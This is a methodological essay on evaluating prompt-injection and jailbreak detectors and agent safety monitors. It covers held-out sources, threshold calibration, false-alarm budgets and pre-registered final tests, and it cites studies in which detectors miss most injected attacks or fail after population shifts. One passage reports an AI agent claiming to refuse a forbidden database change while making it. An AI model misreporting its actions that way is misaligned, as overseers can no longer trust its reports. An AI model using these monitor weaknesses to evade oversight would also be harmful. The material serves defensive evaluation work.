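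Fomin's pooled figure of 0.912 combines scores from 17 separately trained detectors whose scales may differ. On the six mixed datasets individually, AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. That range is more informative than the pooled figure for an operator about to use the detector on a new source.

### Precision depends on the number of sources

Fomin gives a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the pooled AUROC. The interval is narrow because the calculation treats 105,000 prompts as independent. It describes how much the AUROC would change with new prompts from the same 17 datasets, not with new datasets.

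The difference is easy to see in a simple model. Suppose that an evaluator tests K sources with m cases each, that the true rates of different sources vary with standard deviation s, and that the result for a single case has variance v. The standard error of the average rate is then

√( (s² + v/m) / K ).

More cases per source shrink only v/m. Once that term is small, only more sources help.

Fomin's six attack-only datasets contain about 23,000 prompts. The Llama probe caught 75% of them, with a margin of error of about ±0.6 percentage points if the prompts are treated as independent. But its TPR ranges from 43% to 99% across the six datasets, with a standard deviation of 21 points. Treating the datasets as a random sample of possible attack datasets gives an average TPR of 73%, with a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 95%. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many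 datasets. Even the wider interval is optimistic, because public datasets are not a random sample of the attacks an operator will face.

Comparisons between detectors have the same problem. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on five of their six sources and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each source had been held out. Fine-tuning raised AUROC by 0.239 on one source and lowered it by 0.140 on another. The average gain was 0.036, from 5,021 test cases and three training runs per source. But with only six sources, a 95% interval for the average gain runs from about −0.09 to +0.16, so the study doesn't show whether fine-tuning would help on a typical new source.

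A small number of sources also limits what a significance test can show. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a common choice for paired results, and its smallest possible two-sided p-value with K sources is 2/2ᴷ. That is 0.004 for the nine attack datasets that David and Fomin used, but 0.06 for five sources, so even an improvement on all five cannot reach the usual 0.05 level. David and Fomin rely instead on a count: their change to a probe's input helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. These are not 27 independent trials, because the three models were tested on the same nine datasets.

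Training on one dataset and testing on another produces more results without adding sources. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports results for 12 ordered pairs of datasets, and its new method was more accurate than the comparison method in eight. Four datasets are enough to form 12 such pairs, and each dataset would then appear in six of the results.

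A single source can contain less variety than its size suggests. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a published set of jailbreaks in which the prompts share one request and differ mainly in the string of characters added at the end. The researchers built a replacement with 850 different requests, which tests a detector on far more subjects but still on only one method of attack.

### Overlap between sources

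A prompt from a held-out dataset can still appear in training if another dataset contains a copy. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, and all of these duplicates were harmless. Holding out datasets eliminates only leakage within a dataset, although Fomin writes that it eliminates leakage from these duplicates too. The measured false-positive rates on harmless datasets may therefore be too low, and removing the duplicates would probably widen the gap, as Fomin also expects.

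Finding near-duplicates requires a looser comparison. *Gate AI* (2026), which evaluates a detector on 16 public benchmarks, groups prompts whose Jaccard similarity is at least about 0.8 and also looks for near-duplicates across sources. Jaccard similarity is the number of text fragments that two prompts share, divided by the number that occur in either. Quan and colleagues kept identical prompts from appearing on both sides of a split, but they caution that paraphrases still could and that the language model behind the detector may have seen the benchmarks in its original training.

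Text comparison can't detect a shared origin. The 13 datasets in *CorrectGuard* include one called "bipia" and another called "bipia_code", and the rotation holds out only one at a time. Sadhu and colleagues' safety datasets include versions 1.0 and 2.0 of a collection called Aegis. Their detector ranked Aegis 2.0 cases slightly better after training on version 1.0 (0.798) than after training on version 2.0 (0.780). An evaluator should hold out related datasets together, or merge them as Fomin did with the two password datasets.

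### When held-out scores guide choices

A held-out source becomes development data once its score influences the detector, as happened with source C in the email company's log. Fomin tried seven combinations of layer and token position for the Llama probe, and average held-out accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3%. Fomin chose the layer and position for the four-model comparison by held-out accuracy. The reported held-out AUROCs are therefore probably a little too high and the gaps a little too small, though probably not by enough to matter when the gaps are 8 to 16 points.

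Quan and colleagues were stricter and did not use the held-out source for training, validation, choosing the threshold or choosing which saved version of the model to test. A developer who still has to choose a layer can use nested cross-validation, holding out whole datasets in both the inner and outer loops. With seven candidate layers and 17 datasets, this takes 1,921 training runs, which is feasible for a linear probe but not for a large fine-tuned model.

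An alternative that takes less work is to set two or three whole sources aside at the start and leave them unread until the detector is finished. So few sources give only a rough estimate, but they won't have influenced any choice about the detector.

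## Set the decision threshold on separate data

After the email company chooses a version of its detector, it still has to set the minimum score that raises an alarm. Any examples it uses to set this threshold become development data. The table lists five common ways to choose a threshold.

| Method | What the company would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Keep the software's value of 0.5 | The number may mean little for this detector |
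| Best balance on the test set | Pick the threshold with the highest F1 or Youden index on the test emails | The threshold fits those emails, so its rates look too good |
| One per benchmark | Repeat that search for every test collection | Real emails don't come from a known benchmark |
| One global threshold | Pick one value for all the collections together | The FPR can still differ widely between collections |
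| False-alarm budget | Use separate harmless emails to find a threshold that flags at most, say, 1% | It needs many harmless emails from the right population |

The default threshold of 0.5 minimises the total number of errors if the scores are accurate probabilities and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. Neither is usually true. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) found the threshold at which each of three released prompt-injection detectors flagged 1% of 399 harmless prompts. It was 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2, 0.004 for the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, and 0.021 for the smaller version. Even at these low thresholds, the detectors missed between 53% and 84% of the attacks in the same collection, and at 0.5 they would miss at least as many.

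The Youden index is the TPR minus the FPR. It gives a percentage point of either rate the same weight, which rarely suits an operator whose traffic is almost entirely harmless.

### How choosing on the test set flatters the result

Choosing the threshold that performs best on the test set leads to the winner's curse again, this time among thresholds. The chosen threshold tends to be one that a few dangerous cases happen to score just above, which raises the reported TPR.

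Medical researchers have studied this effect for decades, because they choose cut-offs for blood tests and questionnaires in the same way. In simulations such as those in *Bias in Sensitivity and Specificity Caused by Data-Driven Selection of Optimal Cutoff Values* (Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, 2008), choosing a cut-off on the same data used to measure accuracy exaggerated the accuracy, especially in small samples. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on real patients' answers, pooling 100 studies with 44,503 participants, about 10% of whom had major depression. In the pooled data, the cut-off with the highest Youden index was 8 points, and it caught 80.4% of the people with depression.

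Levis and colleagues then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes. In each sample, they measured the TPR both at the cut-off that looked best in that sample and at the fixed cut-off of 8.

| People per sample | Average error in TPR, cut-off chosen on the sample | Average error in TPR, cut-off fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 points | −0.8 points |
| 200 | +4.9 points | +0.2 points |
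| 500 | +2.2 points | +0.1 points |
| 1,000 | +1.8 points | −0.1 points |

The error in the TPR depends mostly on the number of people with depression in the sample. A sample of 1,000 people included about 100 with depression, so a safety test with 100 dangerous cases might overstate the classifier's TPR by roughly 2 points. The average error in the FPR was below 1 point at every sample size.

The chosen cut-offs also ranged from 2 to 21 points in samples of 100 and from 5 to 11 in samples of 1,000, although every sample came from the same population. If two teams publish different "optimal" thresholds for the same detector, the difference may therefore be due to chance alone.

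*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers of toxic text at two thresholds, one of which is the lowest score that any harmful case received in the evaluation set. This threshold guarantees a TPR of 100% on that set, whatever the classifier's quality. New harmful cases could still score lower. With 100 harmful cases in the set, for example, the share of new ones that do so could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

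Choosing a threshold for each benchmark repeats the search on smaller sets. *Gate AI*, a company's evaluation of its own detector, shows how much this can change the scores. With one threshold for all benchmarks, the detector had an F1 of 80.2 on 125 cases from BIPIA, a collection of injections hidden in documents, and 74.6 on 400 cases from ILION-Bench. The company then adjusted the threshold on each benchmark to match a competitor's published FPR, and the scores rose to 91.9 and 83.6. It acknowledges that this is "double-dipping", because it used the same cases to set the threshold and to calculate the score. Some of the gain may be real, since different inputs can suit different thresholds, but a customer could get it only by knowing which kind of input had arrived.

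### A vendor's single global threshold

The main results in *Gate AI* use one threshold for all 16 public benchmarks, which together contain 12,111 cases. The company scored the cases by five-fold cross-validation, then used the same scores to choose the threshold with the highest F1 among thresholds with an overall false positive rate of at most 1%.

This design prevents the company from giving each benchmark a favourable threshold, and it tells readers which false-alarm rate goes with each detection rate. The limit on the FPR also makes a large difference:

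| Threshold | TPR | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 with an FPR of at most 1% | 95.4% | 1.0% | 97.4 |
| Highest F1 with no limit | 98.9% | 4.2% | 98.7 |

F1 is higher at the threshold with four times as many false alarms because about 73% of the test cases are attacks (calculated from the reported figures). If attacks made up 1% of the traffic and each threshold kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, F1 would be about 65 for the stricter threshold and 32 for the other. So a threshold that maximises F1 on a benchmark is the best one only for that benchmark's mix of cases.

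In *Gate AI*, the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 across the five rounds, while F1 stayed between 98.5 and 98.7. The data hardly determined the threshold, so the stability the paper claims applies only to F1.

The overall FPR of 1.0% is not an independent measurement, because the company required that rate when it searched for a threshold on the same scores it then reported. (One passage attributes the threshold to separate validation data, but the descriptions of the search and the results do not.) The resulting bias is probably small, since the company chose only one number and had roughly 3,300 harmless cases. The average also hides differences between benchmarks, which is a larger problem. For example, the detector flagged 2.7% of the prompts in NotInject, which are harmless but contain words typical of attacks.

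The five groups in the main analysis could also share near-duplicates, because the company kept near-duplicates in the same group only in a secondary check. The detector that customers receive was also trained further on internal data, so its scores may differ from those of the tested version. If they do, the published threshold would no longer produce the published rates.

### How many harmless cases a false-alarm budget needs

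A company can avoid choosing the threshold on its test data by setting a limit on false alarms and choosing a threshold that meets it on separate harmless cases. It must keep these cases out of training, because a detector tends to give harmless texts from its training data lower scores than new ones. A threshold based on the training texts would therefore be too low.

A threshold that flags exactly the budgeted share of the calibration cases has a true FPR above the budget about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, found this on 1,000 simulated datasets with a budget of 5%, and five-fold cross-validation did no better. By chance, the score that cuts off the top 5% of a sample is below the population's cutoff about as often as above it. When Gao set a threshold this way for the refusal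 probe, with a budget of 10%, the FPR on the test data was 11.4%.

The company needs a margin to be confident of staying within the budget. Suppose it has m independent harmless units and sets the threshold at their highest score, the most cautious choice they allow, raising an alarm only for scores strictly above it. Let a be the budget and d the risk of exceeding it that the company will accept.

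The threshold is too low if more than a share a of the harmless population scores above it. This can happen only if none of the m calibration units came from the highest-scoring share a of the population. Each unit falls outside that share with probability 1 − a, so all m do with probability (1 − a)ᵐ. The company therefore needs

(1 − a)ᵐ ≤ d, or m ≥ log d / log(1 − a).

The inequality changes direction because log(1 − a) is negative. At 95% confidence, d is 0.05, and the smallest calibration sets are:

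| False-alarm budget | Independent harmless units needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the budget applies to tasks, each task counts once, and its score is the highest among its emails. If the company's 20,000 calibration emails came from 500 tasks with forty emails each, they would provide only 500 task scores. That is enough for a budget of 1% but not for 0.1%.

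With more units, the company can use a lower threshold and catch more attacks. If it uses the r-th highest calibration score, the threshold is too low only if fewer than r units came from the highest-scoring share a. The probability of that is at most

Σ C(m, j) aʲ (1 − a)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to r − 1,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of m. The company takes the largest r for which this sum is at most d. Statisticians call the r-th highest score an order statistic, and Tong and colleagues turned the bound into a general procedure for classifiers. For a budget of 1% at 95% confidence, it gives:

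| Harmless units | Threshold | Calibration units flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | Highest score | 0 |
| 1,000 | 5th highest score | 4 (0.4%) |
| 10,000 | 84th highest score | 83 (0.83%) |

A small calibration set reduces detections because the company has to leave most of its false-alarm budget unused. The bound covers only false alarms, so it doesn't guarantee that the threshold catches anything.

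A budget for the false positive rate (FPR) applies to the harmless population as a whole, not to each group within it. In one of Gao's tests on agents, a text baseline with a 5% budget flagged 2 of 75 harmless cases (2.7%). But both were among the 14 that involved the messaging service Slack, so the FPR for that group was 14%.

Tied scores make the rule more cautious. The first invented detector gave 2 of its 1,000 harmless cases a score of 0.8 and 8 a score of 0.6, so the fifth highest score is 0.6. If the company raises alarms only above 0.6, the detector flags 2 harmless cases and catches 70% of the dangerous ones. Raising alarms at exactly 0.6 too would catch 90% of the dangerous cases, but it would also flag all 10 of those harmless cases, and the bound would no longer apply.

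Scores that nearly tie can make alarms unstable. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that scores from OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120b crowd so closely near 1 that the threshold for a 1% false positive rate lies within 0.00000001 of 1. Numerical noise then determined some of the verdicts, and 17% to 25% of them changed from one run to the next. Karne used the majority verdict of three runs.

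Sometimes no threshold can be certified, and the evaluation should report that. For a test on a web agent, Gao had 23 independent harmless units, too few to certify a threshold for an FPR budget of 5% or 10%. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, which Gao reports as an abstention, not as an FPR of zero. The 23 units could have supported a budget of about 12%, or a budget of 10% at 91% confidence. A stricter guarantee would require more units.

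### Thresholds move between harmless populations

The bound is guaranteed only if the calibration units and the cases the detector later classifies come from the same population. Even two collections of ordinary chatbot conversations can differ enough to violate this condition. Karne set thresholds for seven monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless prompts from another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. With 10,000 prompts, chance typically shifts the FPR by only about 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to explain the increase.

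Thresholds that flagged 1% of the LMSYS prompts flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts. In the LMSYS set, 79% of prompts are in English, compared with 46% in WildChat, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contain markers that replace personal information. Either difference could affect the scores.

The shift can be larger when the calibration prompts come from a curated dataset. *Beyond AUROC* evaluates MTK, a detector that reads a language model's activations. The researchers set its threshold to give a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of written instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, the FPR ranged from 12% to 27% across four language models.

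Biswas set the thresholds for the three prompt-injection detectors using the prompts in the first row, which is why that row is 1.0%. Biswas then applied the same thresholds to other harmless texts.

| Harmless texts | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2, larger | Prompt Guard 2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that set the threshold | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Prompts from a jailbreak dataset | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% |
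| Emails and tables | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| Prompts with words typical of attacks | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

No detector's false alarm rate stayed near 1% on every dataset, and the detector with the fewest false alarms on the jailbreak dataset had the most on emails and tables. An operator could not have predicted this from the calibration prompts.

Biswas also reports that the detectors were confident when they missed an attack. Their average confidence that a missed attack was harmless, measured as 1 minus the score, was between 0.99 and 1.00 on every kind of attack with enough misses to measure. The low thresholds partly guarantee this result, because a missed attack must score below the threshold. No threshold was above 0.028, so this confidence could not fall below 0.972.

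More than half of the attacks in the collection that Biswas used for calibration scored below 0.03. If an operator sent only uncertain cases to a human reviewer, such as those with scores between 0.2 and 0.8, the reviewer would still not see these attacks.

A statistical margin does not protect against a change of population either. In Gao's other prospective test, 100 independent harmless cases supported a threshold for a false-alarm budget of 10%, but the probe then raised false alarms on 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%). If both sets came from the same population, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would be about 0.2%.

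*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails that rely on text similarity, reports an even larger change. A threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless calibration replies flagged 8% of new harmless replies from one model and 36% from another. The new replies came from different request templates and source formats, and the results do not show which difference was responsible. For the first model, moving to this threshold also cut correct detections from 11 of 19 to 1.

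### Recalibrate locally or keep the registered threshold

Suppose a customer installs the email detector and finds that it interrupts 9% of harmless tasks instead of the promised 2%. The customer can keep the threshold that the company registered before testing, or use its own email to choose a new one. A new threshold may well serve users better.

Biswas found that a Qwen language model, prompted to judge whether a text contains an injection, separated documents with hidden instructions from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.909. But at the threshold set on standalone prompts, it missed 80.5% of those attacks and flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents. Recalibrating to a lower threshold, set on harmless documents, would probably catch many more attacks and still keep the FPR within 1%.

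Changing the threshold cannot fix poor ranking. ProtectAI-v2 had an AUROC of 0.424 on the same kind of attack, so it usually scored the harmless documents higher than the attacks. If its threshold were raised until it flagged 1% of the harmless documents instead of 40%, it would detect few attacks. Similarly, in *Beyond AUROC*, resetting thresholds on real users' prompts reduced false alarms but revealed whole families of jailbreaks that the detectors mostly missed.

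A result at the new threshold also doesn't test the company's original claim. If the registered threshold interrupts 9% of harmless tasks, the claim of 2% has failed for this customer, even if another threshold gives 2% on the same tasks. The customer should therefore first apply the registered threshold to all the local test data and record both rates. If it has enough independent tasks, it can then use some of the harmless ones to set a new threshold and the others to measure the new rates. Those rates support a new claim about the recalibrated detector.

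Local data may also contain attacks, because nobody has checked every email. If the customer calibrates on 1,000 supposedly harmless tasks with a false-alarm budget of 1%, the fifth highest score becomes the threshold. Five unnoticed attacks with very high scores could therefore raise the threshold to the level of an attack. The customer would see few false alarms and might not realise that the detector had stopped catching similar attacks. Reading the highest-scoring calibration emails would reveal these attacks, and removing them would correct the threshold, as long as the customer didn't also remove harmless emails that the detector scores highly.

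Probes also need recalibration when the model they read is updated, because the update can change their scores even if the traffic stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts a threshold as damaged if an update at least doubles the FPR or cuts it to half or less. It compares the old threshold with one reset on stored calibration data. A company that keeps its harmless calibration emails can reset its threshold after each update by running them through the new model and applying the original rule. This accounts for the change in the model, but the company needs recent emails to account for changes in what people write.

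## Freeze the candidate and run the final test once

The email company now has a detector and a threshold, but it has measured both only on data that influenced its choices. For a final test, it freezes one candidate, which means fixing a complete version of the detector with its preprocessing, weights and rule for combining scores. It then runs that candidate once on data that did not influence any choice about it. The company can also pre-register the test by making a dated record of the threshold, the result required to pass and the planned analysis before it has any results.

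### The procedure

1. Choose one candidate. A company that tests three and reports the best is still selecting, and the winner's score will be too high.
2. Write down every item in the table below.
3. Rehearse the whole run on development data, including the scoring.
4. Compute a checksum, also called a hash, of every file, and deposit the dated record where the company cannot edit it.
5. Run the candidate once on all the test cases.
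6. Keep the runs that crash or time out, and count them as the record prescribes.
7. Report the registered result first, then every deviation from the record.

| What the company fixes | Entry for the email detector | Later choice this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, and the model that a probe reads | Checksums of both | Swapping in a version that does better on the test |
| Prompt and preprocessing | Remove formatting, split long emails | Changing the input after seeing which attacks the detector missed |
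| Score aggregation | A task's score is its highest email score | Switching to an average, or to rates per email, if those look better |
| Threshold | 0.62, with alarms only above it | Moving the threshold to catch a few near misses |
| Label rules | Two specialists label each email without seeing its score | Relabelling a missed attack as harmless |
| Exclusions | Only tasks that crash before the first email arrives | Dropping awkward cases as "invalid" |
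| Minimum sample | 100 tasks with injections and 500 harmless ones | Stopping while the result looks good, or adding cases until it does |
| Pass bar | Alarms in at least 80% of tasks with injections and at most 2% of harmless ones | Calling 74% a success |
| Analysis code | One script, with its checksum | Picking another statistic or a favourable subgroup |

The rehearsal matters because a bug found after the run forces a choice between keeping a wrong result and making an unplanned correction. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) describe such a bug in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*. When one software package was missing, their scoring code marked 0.5 as wrong if the reference answer was ½, without warning. They changed the code to stop when the package is missing.

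Each entry must be exact enough that two people would compute the same result from it. For every pass bar, *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) gives the statistic, the threshold, the denominator, how to treat invalid results and ties, the frozen file that contains the rule, and the outcome.

An ambiguous word in a registered criterion can leave the result undecided. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured how often AI agents damage a company's database, running each task many times because the damage varied from run to run. One registered criterion was a "pooled" miss rate above 0.5, where the miss rate is the chance that a single run looks clean when the model does sometimes cause damage on that task. "Pooled" could mean that every pair of model and task counts equally, which gives 0.575 and meets the criterion, or that pairs count in proportion to their damage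 events, which gives 0.494 and fails it. Khurdi treats the first reading as primary but reports both.

The choice of unit can matter even more. In one of Gao's tests, an agent attempted each case ten times, and the registered unit was the set of ten attempts. Gao later recalculated the results using only one attempt per case, repeating the calculation for each of the ten. At a false-alarm budget of 10%, the text baseline's TPR ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which attempt was used. Someone who chose the unit after seeing these results could have reported either extreme.

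### How many cases a pass bar needs

A detector can pass or fail by luck. The table shows how often the email detector would flag at least 80% of the tasks with injections, for three possible values of its true TPR.

| Tasks with injections | True TPR 75% | True TPR 80% | True TPR 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30% | 59% | 86% |
| 100 | 15% | 56% | 93% |
| 400 | 1% | 53% | over 99% |

With 40 tasks, a detector that falls short by 5 points passes almost a third of the time. The company could set a stricter bar by requiring the test to show with 95% confidence that the true TPR is at least 80%. The detector would have to catch at least 87 of 100 tasks, or 37 of 40. Both bars are legitimate, but they support different claims, so the company has to record which one applies.

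### Locked old data and new data

The company could run its final test on the 2,000 texts from A and B that it set aside before development. This would be a locked retrospective test, because the texts existed before the freeze. It could instead run a prospective test on emails that staff receive after the freeze.

A locked test is reliable only if its texts played no part in building the detector. An engineer may have read some of them, or the language model behind the detector may have been trained on them if they come from a public collection. Emails written after the detector was frozen avoid this problem. They also reflect changes in what people write and how attackers work.

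*Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of test on one frozen model. The model searches satellite radar images for a kind of ocean wave, and experts check the images it flags. The researchers sealed a test set of 30,740 images, 5% of which showed such waves, chose the threshold on other data, and then tested the model on the sealed set once. Later they measured the same model on live images during a period they had registered in advance.

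| | Sealed old images | Live images |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.993 | 0.933 |
| Precision | 93% | 79% |

On the sealed set, about one in 14 flagged images was a false positive, compared with one in five on live images. The live TPR was 67%, although the researchers had chosen a threshold meant to keep it at 80% or above. They had predicted a small drop and report that the actual drop was larger. The fall in AUROC means the model ranked live images less well, so the threshold was not the only problem. One possible reason is that the sealed set contained new images of places that also appeared in the training data.

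A prospective test has limits too. If the company's security team writes new attacks from its old templates, they will differ from the old attacks only in date. Gao's prospective tests used newly generated agent runs, but the tasks came from existing benchmarks, and the agent in both tests was the same 7-billion-parameter model.

The result also applies only to the frozen candidate, which for a probe includes the model whose activations it reads. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* reports a case in which replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version raised the probe's FPR at a frozen threshold from 1.0% to 15.1%, although its AUROC fell by less than 0.01. Passing the test before such an update is therefore poor evidence of how often the probe will raise false alarms afterward.

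### Two prospective tests of agent monitors

Gao's tests show how a careful final test can end without a usable detector. One test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with tools that return planted instructions. The monitors scored each attempt just after the agent read the planted text and before its next action, to predict whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal.

Gao froze the agent, the probe's layer, the thresholds and a list of 1,190 attempts, ten for each of 119 cases. Estimates from the training data already suggested that the probe would add nothing to the text baseline, with AUROCs of 0.892 and 0.902. Gao ran the planned test anyway and kept the 25 attempts that failed to complete instead of replacing them.

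Only 602 attempts, from 82 cases, reached the point where the monitors could score them. The agent obeyed the attacker at least once in 38 of these cases and behaved safely at least once in 75, with 31 cases counted in both groups. For each monitor, the table shows how many of the 38 unsafe cases it caught and how many of the 75 safe cases it falsely flagged.

| Monitor | AUROC | Caught, 5% budget | False alarms, 5% budget | Caught, 10% budget | False alarms, 10% budget |
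|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text baseline | 0.786 | 2 | 2 | 22 | 15 (20.0%) |
| Main probe (last token) | 0.803 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 14 (18.7%) |
| Joint | 0.799 | 1 | 0 | 22 | 15 (20.0%) |
| Secondary probe (average over the request) | 0.922 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The secondary probe had the highest AUROC but raised no alarms at the 5% budget. It caught 0 of 38 positives, so its true TPR at that threshold is probably below about 9%. Its AUROC is not directly comparable with the others, because it is computed over single attempts and theirs over whole cases. It does show that the probe's scores carry information about what the agent will do, but not that the probe can raise useful alarms.

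At the 10% budget, the three other monitors caught more than half of the unsafe cases but raised about twice as many false alarms as permitted, probably because the calibration cases differed from the test cases. These thresholds therefore fail for this test population. Better thresholds may exist, but Gao would have to set them on other data and test again.

The test also had only 38 unsafe cases, two short of its registered minimum of 40. Gao added none and labelled the test "support-insufficient". The main probe would have failed even if it had caught two more cases, with 4 of 40 caught at the 5% budget and 22 of 40 at the 10% budget, when the pass bar was 80% at each. The label was still warranted, because a registered minimum has to apply even when the shortfall is small. Only 82 of the 119 planned cases were usable, which suggests that evaluators should plan for many more cases than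 they need.

The other test used ST-WebAgentBench, where an agent operates customer-management software in a browser and the monitors predict whether it will fail at its task. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 and the text baseline's was 0.850. Adding the probe to the baseline raised AUROC by about 0.02, but the interval for that gain includes zero. The monitors abstained at both budgets because 23 calibration cases were too few to certify a threshold. The test also had only 28 independent harmless cases, one fewer than the registered minimum of 29.

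This outcome supports the claim that the score ranks failures better than chance, but it doesn't support any claim about alarms. The shortage of calibration cases was visible before anyone opened the test data, so the email company could add a rule to its record to collect more harmless tasks before the final run if it has too few to certify a threshold.

After the AgentDojo test, Gao found a mismatch between the code and the statistical guarantee. The guarantee requires an alarm only when a score is above the threshold, but the code also raised one when the score equalled the threshold. Gao changed the code and disclosed that the change came after the test. No test score equalled a threshold, so the alarms stayed the same. Readers can judge this correction because the paper gives the old rule, the new rule, the timing and the effect on the results.

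### When the result misses the bar

Mo and colleagues looked for a rule that stops a language model's reasoning early, once its answer seems to have settled. They tested 3,520 rules against three pass bars. To pass the strictest, a rule had to lose at most 1 percentage point of accuracy, save at least 10% of tokens overall, and save some tokens in at least 80% of the test settings. They had committed in advance to report that no rule passed, if that happened, rather than lower a bar.

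No rule passed any of the three bars on the development data. The best rule within the 1-point accuracy limit saved 0.2%. On the training data, 478 rules had passed, so researchers with only that data could have reported a success. If every problem had counted equally, instead of every combination of model, benchmark and random seed, the best saving on the development data would have been 9.1%. Switching to that average and lowering the bar to 9% might each have seemed reasonable afterwards, and together they could have turned a clear failure into a pass. A different method, which uses the model's confidence, passed all three bars, so they were achievable.

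Khurdi had registered a minimum of eight model-task pairs with damage, but found five. Adding weaker models, which tend to cause more damage, would probably have supplied the other three. Khurdi did not add them because doing so would have met the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose, and reports the result as underpowered.

Khurdi had seen one model say it was refusing a forbidden change while making it, in 12 of 16 runs, and suspected that agents in general do this. Under the same record, that claim required the same pattern in at least one of two new models. The new models caused damage in 12 and 4 runs, but only one of those 16 damaging runs included a refusal, so the general claim failed. Sadhu and colleagues also report in their abstract that their detector missed a registered criterion for beating simple baselines.

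### After a failed test and a repair

Suppose the final test shows that the email detector misses injections in forwarded messages, and the company retrains it on more such injections. The repaired detector will probably do better on the same test, partly because the company designed the repair from that test's errors. The old test is now development data. It can show whether the repair fixed the known fault, but the repaired detector is a new candidate and needs new test data.

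Khurdi applies this rule to the test software as well. The record specifies that if the software is fixed after a held-out model has run, that model no longer counts as held out, and this part of the study must restart with another model. Even fixing an ordinary bug can bias the result, because someone who has seen the results may look harder for bugs that lowered the score than for bugs that raised it.

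Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, ran three such tests. Their system answers questions when a retrieved document contradicts what the language model learned in training. They did not count the first test as evidence because its scoring rule was too lenient. In the second, the system failed to beat simpler methods because one of its components often chose an intermediate fact as the answer.

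On the second test's questions, removing those candidate answers raised the system's score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) from 23.9 to 46.5, about the same as the 45.5 for GenRead, one of the best competing methods. Pham and Tran did not count this as a pass. They retrained the component and ran a third test on new datasets. On one of these, with the language model Llama, the repaired system scored −29.1, behind GenRead's −9.5 but ahead of most of the other methods. The datasets differ too much for this contrast to measure overfitting, but the rescored second test did not show that the system could fall this far behind GenRead.

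Repeated testing can let a detector pass by chance, even if each test uses new data. If passing requires catching at least 80 of 100 attacks, a detector with a true TPR of 75% has a 15% chance of passing a single test. If the company can test it on up to five new sets, the chance of at least one pass is 55%. A report of a retest therefore has to include every earlier failure and what changed between tests.

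A rule for choosing a detector also needs to be tested on data that weren't used to design it. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) inspected results on two datasets to develop a rule for choosing the training settings of image classifiers that will face unfamiliar kinds of images. Zaveri then froze the rule and tested it on two other datasets. Accuracy averaged 0.1 percentage points higher than with ordinary validation, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0. It was higher on five of the 14 test domains and lower on nine.

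The rule chose among the 16 settings with the best ordinary scores, and it lost all six times that it chose one from the lower half of that list. Limiting the list to the top eight might therefore work better. But that idea comes from the confirmation data, so Zaveri concludes that the new rule would need to be tested on fresh datasets.

### Whether outsiders can trust the record

A company that keeps its record private could write it after the test, or write several records and show only the one that fits the results. Some researchers acknowledge this weakness. Mo and colleagues explain that they use "preregistered" to mean fixed and hashed in their own repository, not deposited with a third party. Zaveri uses "frozen" to mean a documented order of events, not a public registration.

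Publishing a hash of the record lets anyone check later that the record the company reveals is the same file. But the hash contains no date, so the company could have computed it after seeing the results. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of an image classifier, publishes hashes of its model and settings, and acknowledges that its archive cannot independently confirm every detail of the order in which the steps ran. Khurdi marked the frozen files with a tag in Git, a program that tracks versions of files. Git takes its dates from the user's own computer, so a tag's date is convincing only if an outside service recorded when the tag arrived.

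Depositing the record in a public registry shows that it existed before the run. If the registry lists every deposit, it is harder for a company to deposit several records and disclose only one. A company that doesn't want attackers to learn its threshold can deposit only a hash of the record and reveal the record later.

Even with a reliable date, someone could already have scored the test data. An outside custodian can address this by holding the data, running the frozen detector and reporting the result. This costs money, and the custodian needs access to private emails. Using emails that arrive after the deposit date avoids most of the problem without a custodian, although the company could still discard an unfavourable run and collect another month of mail.

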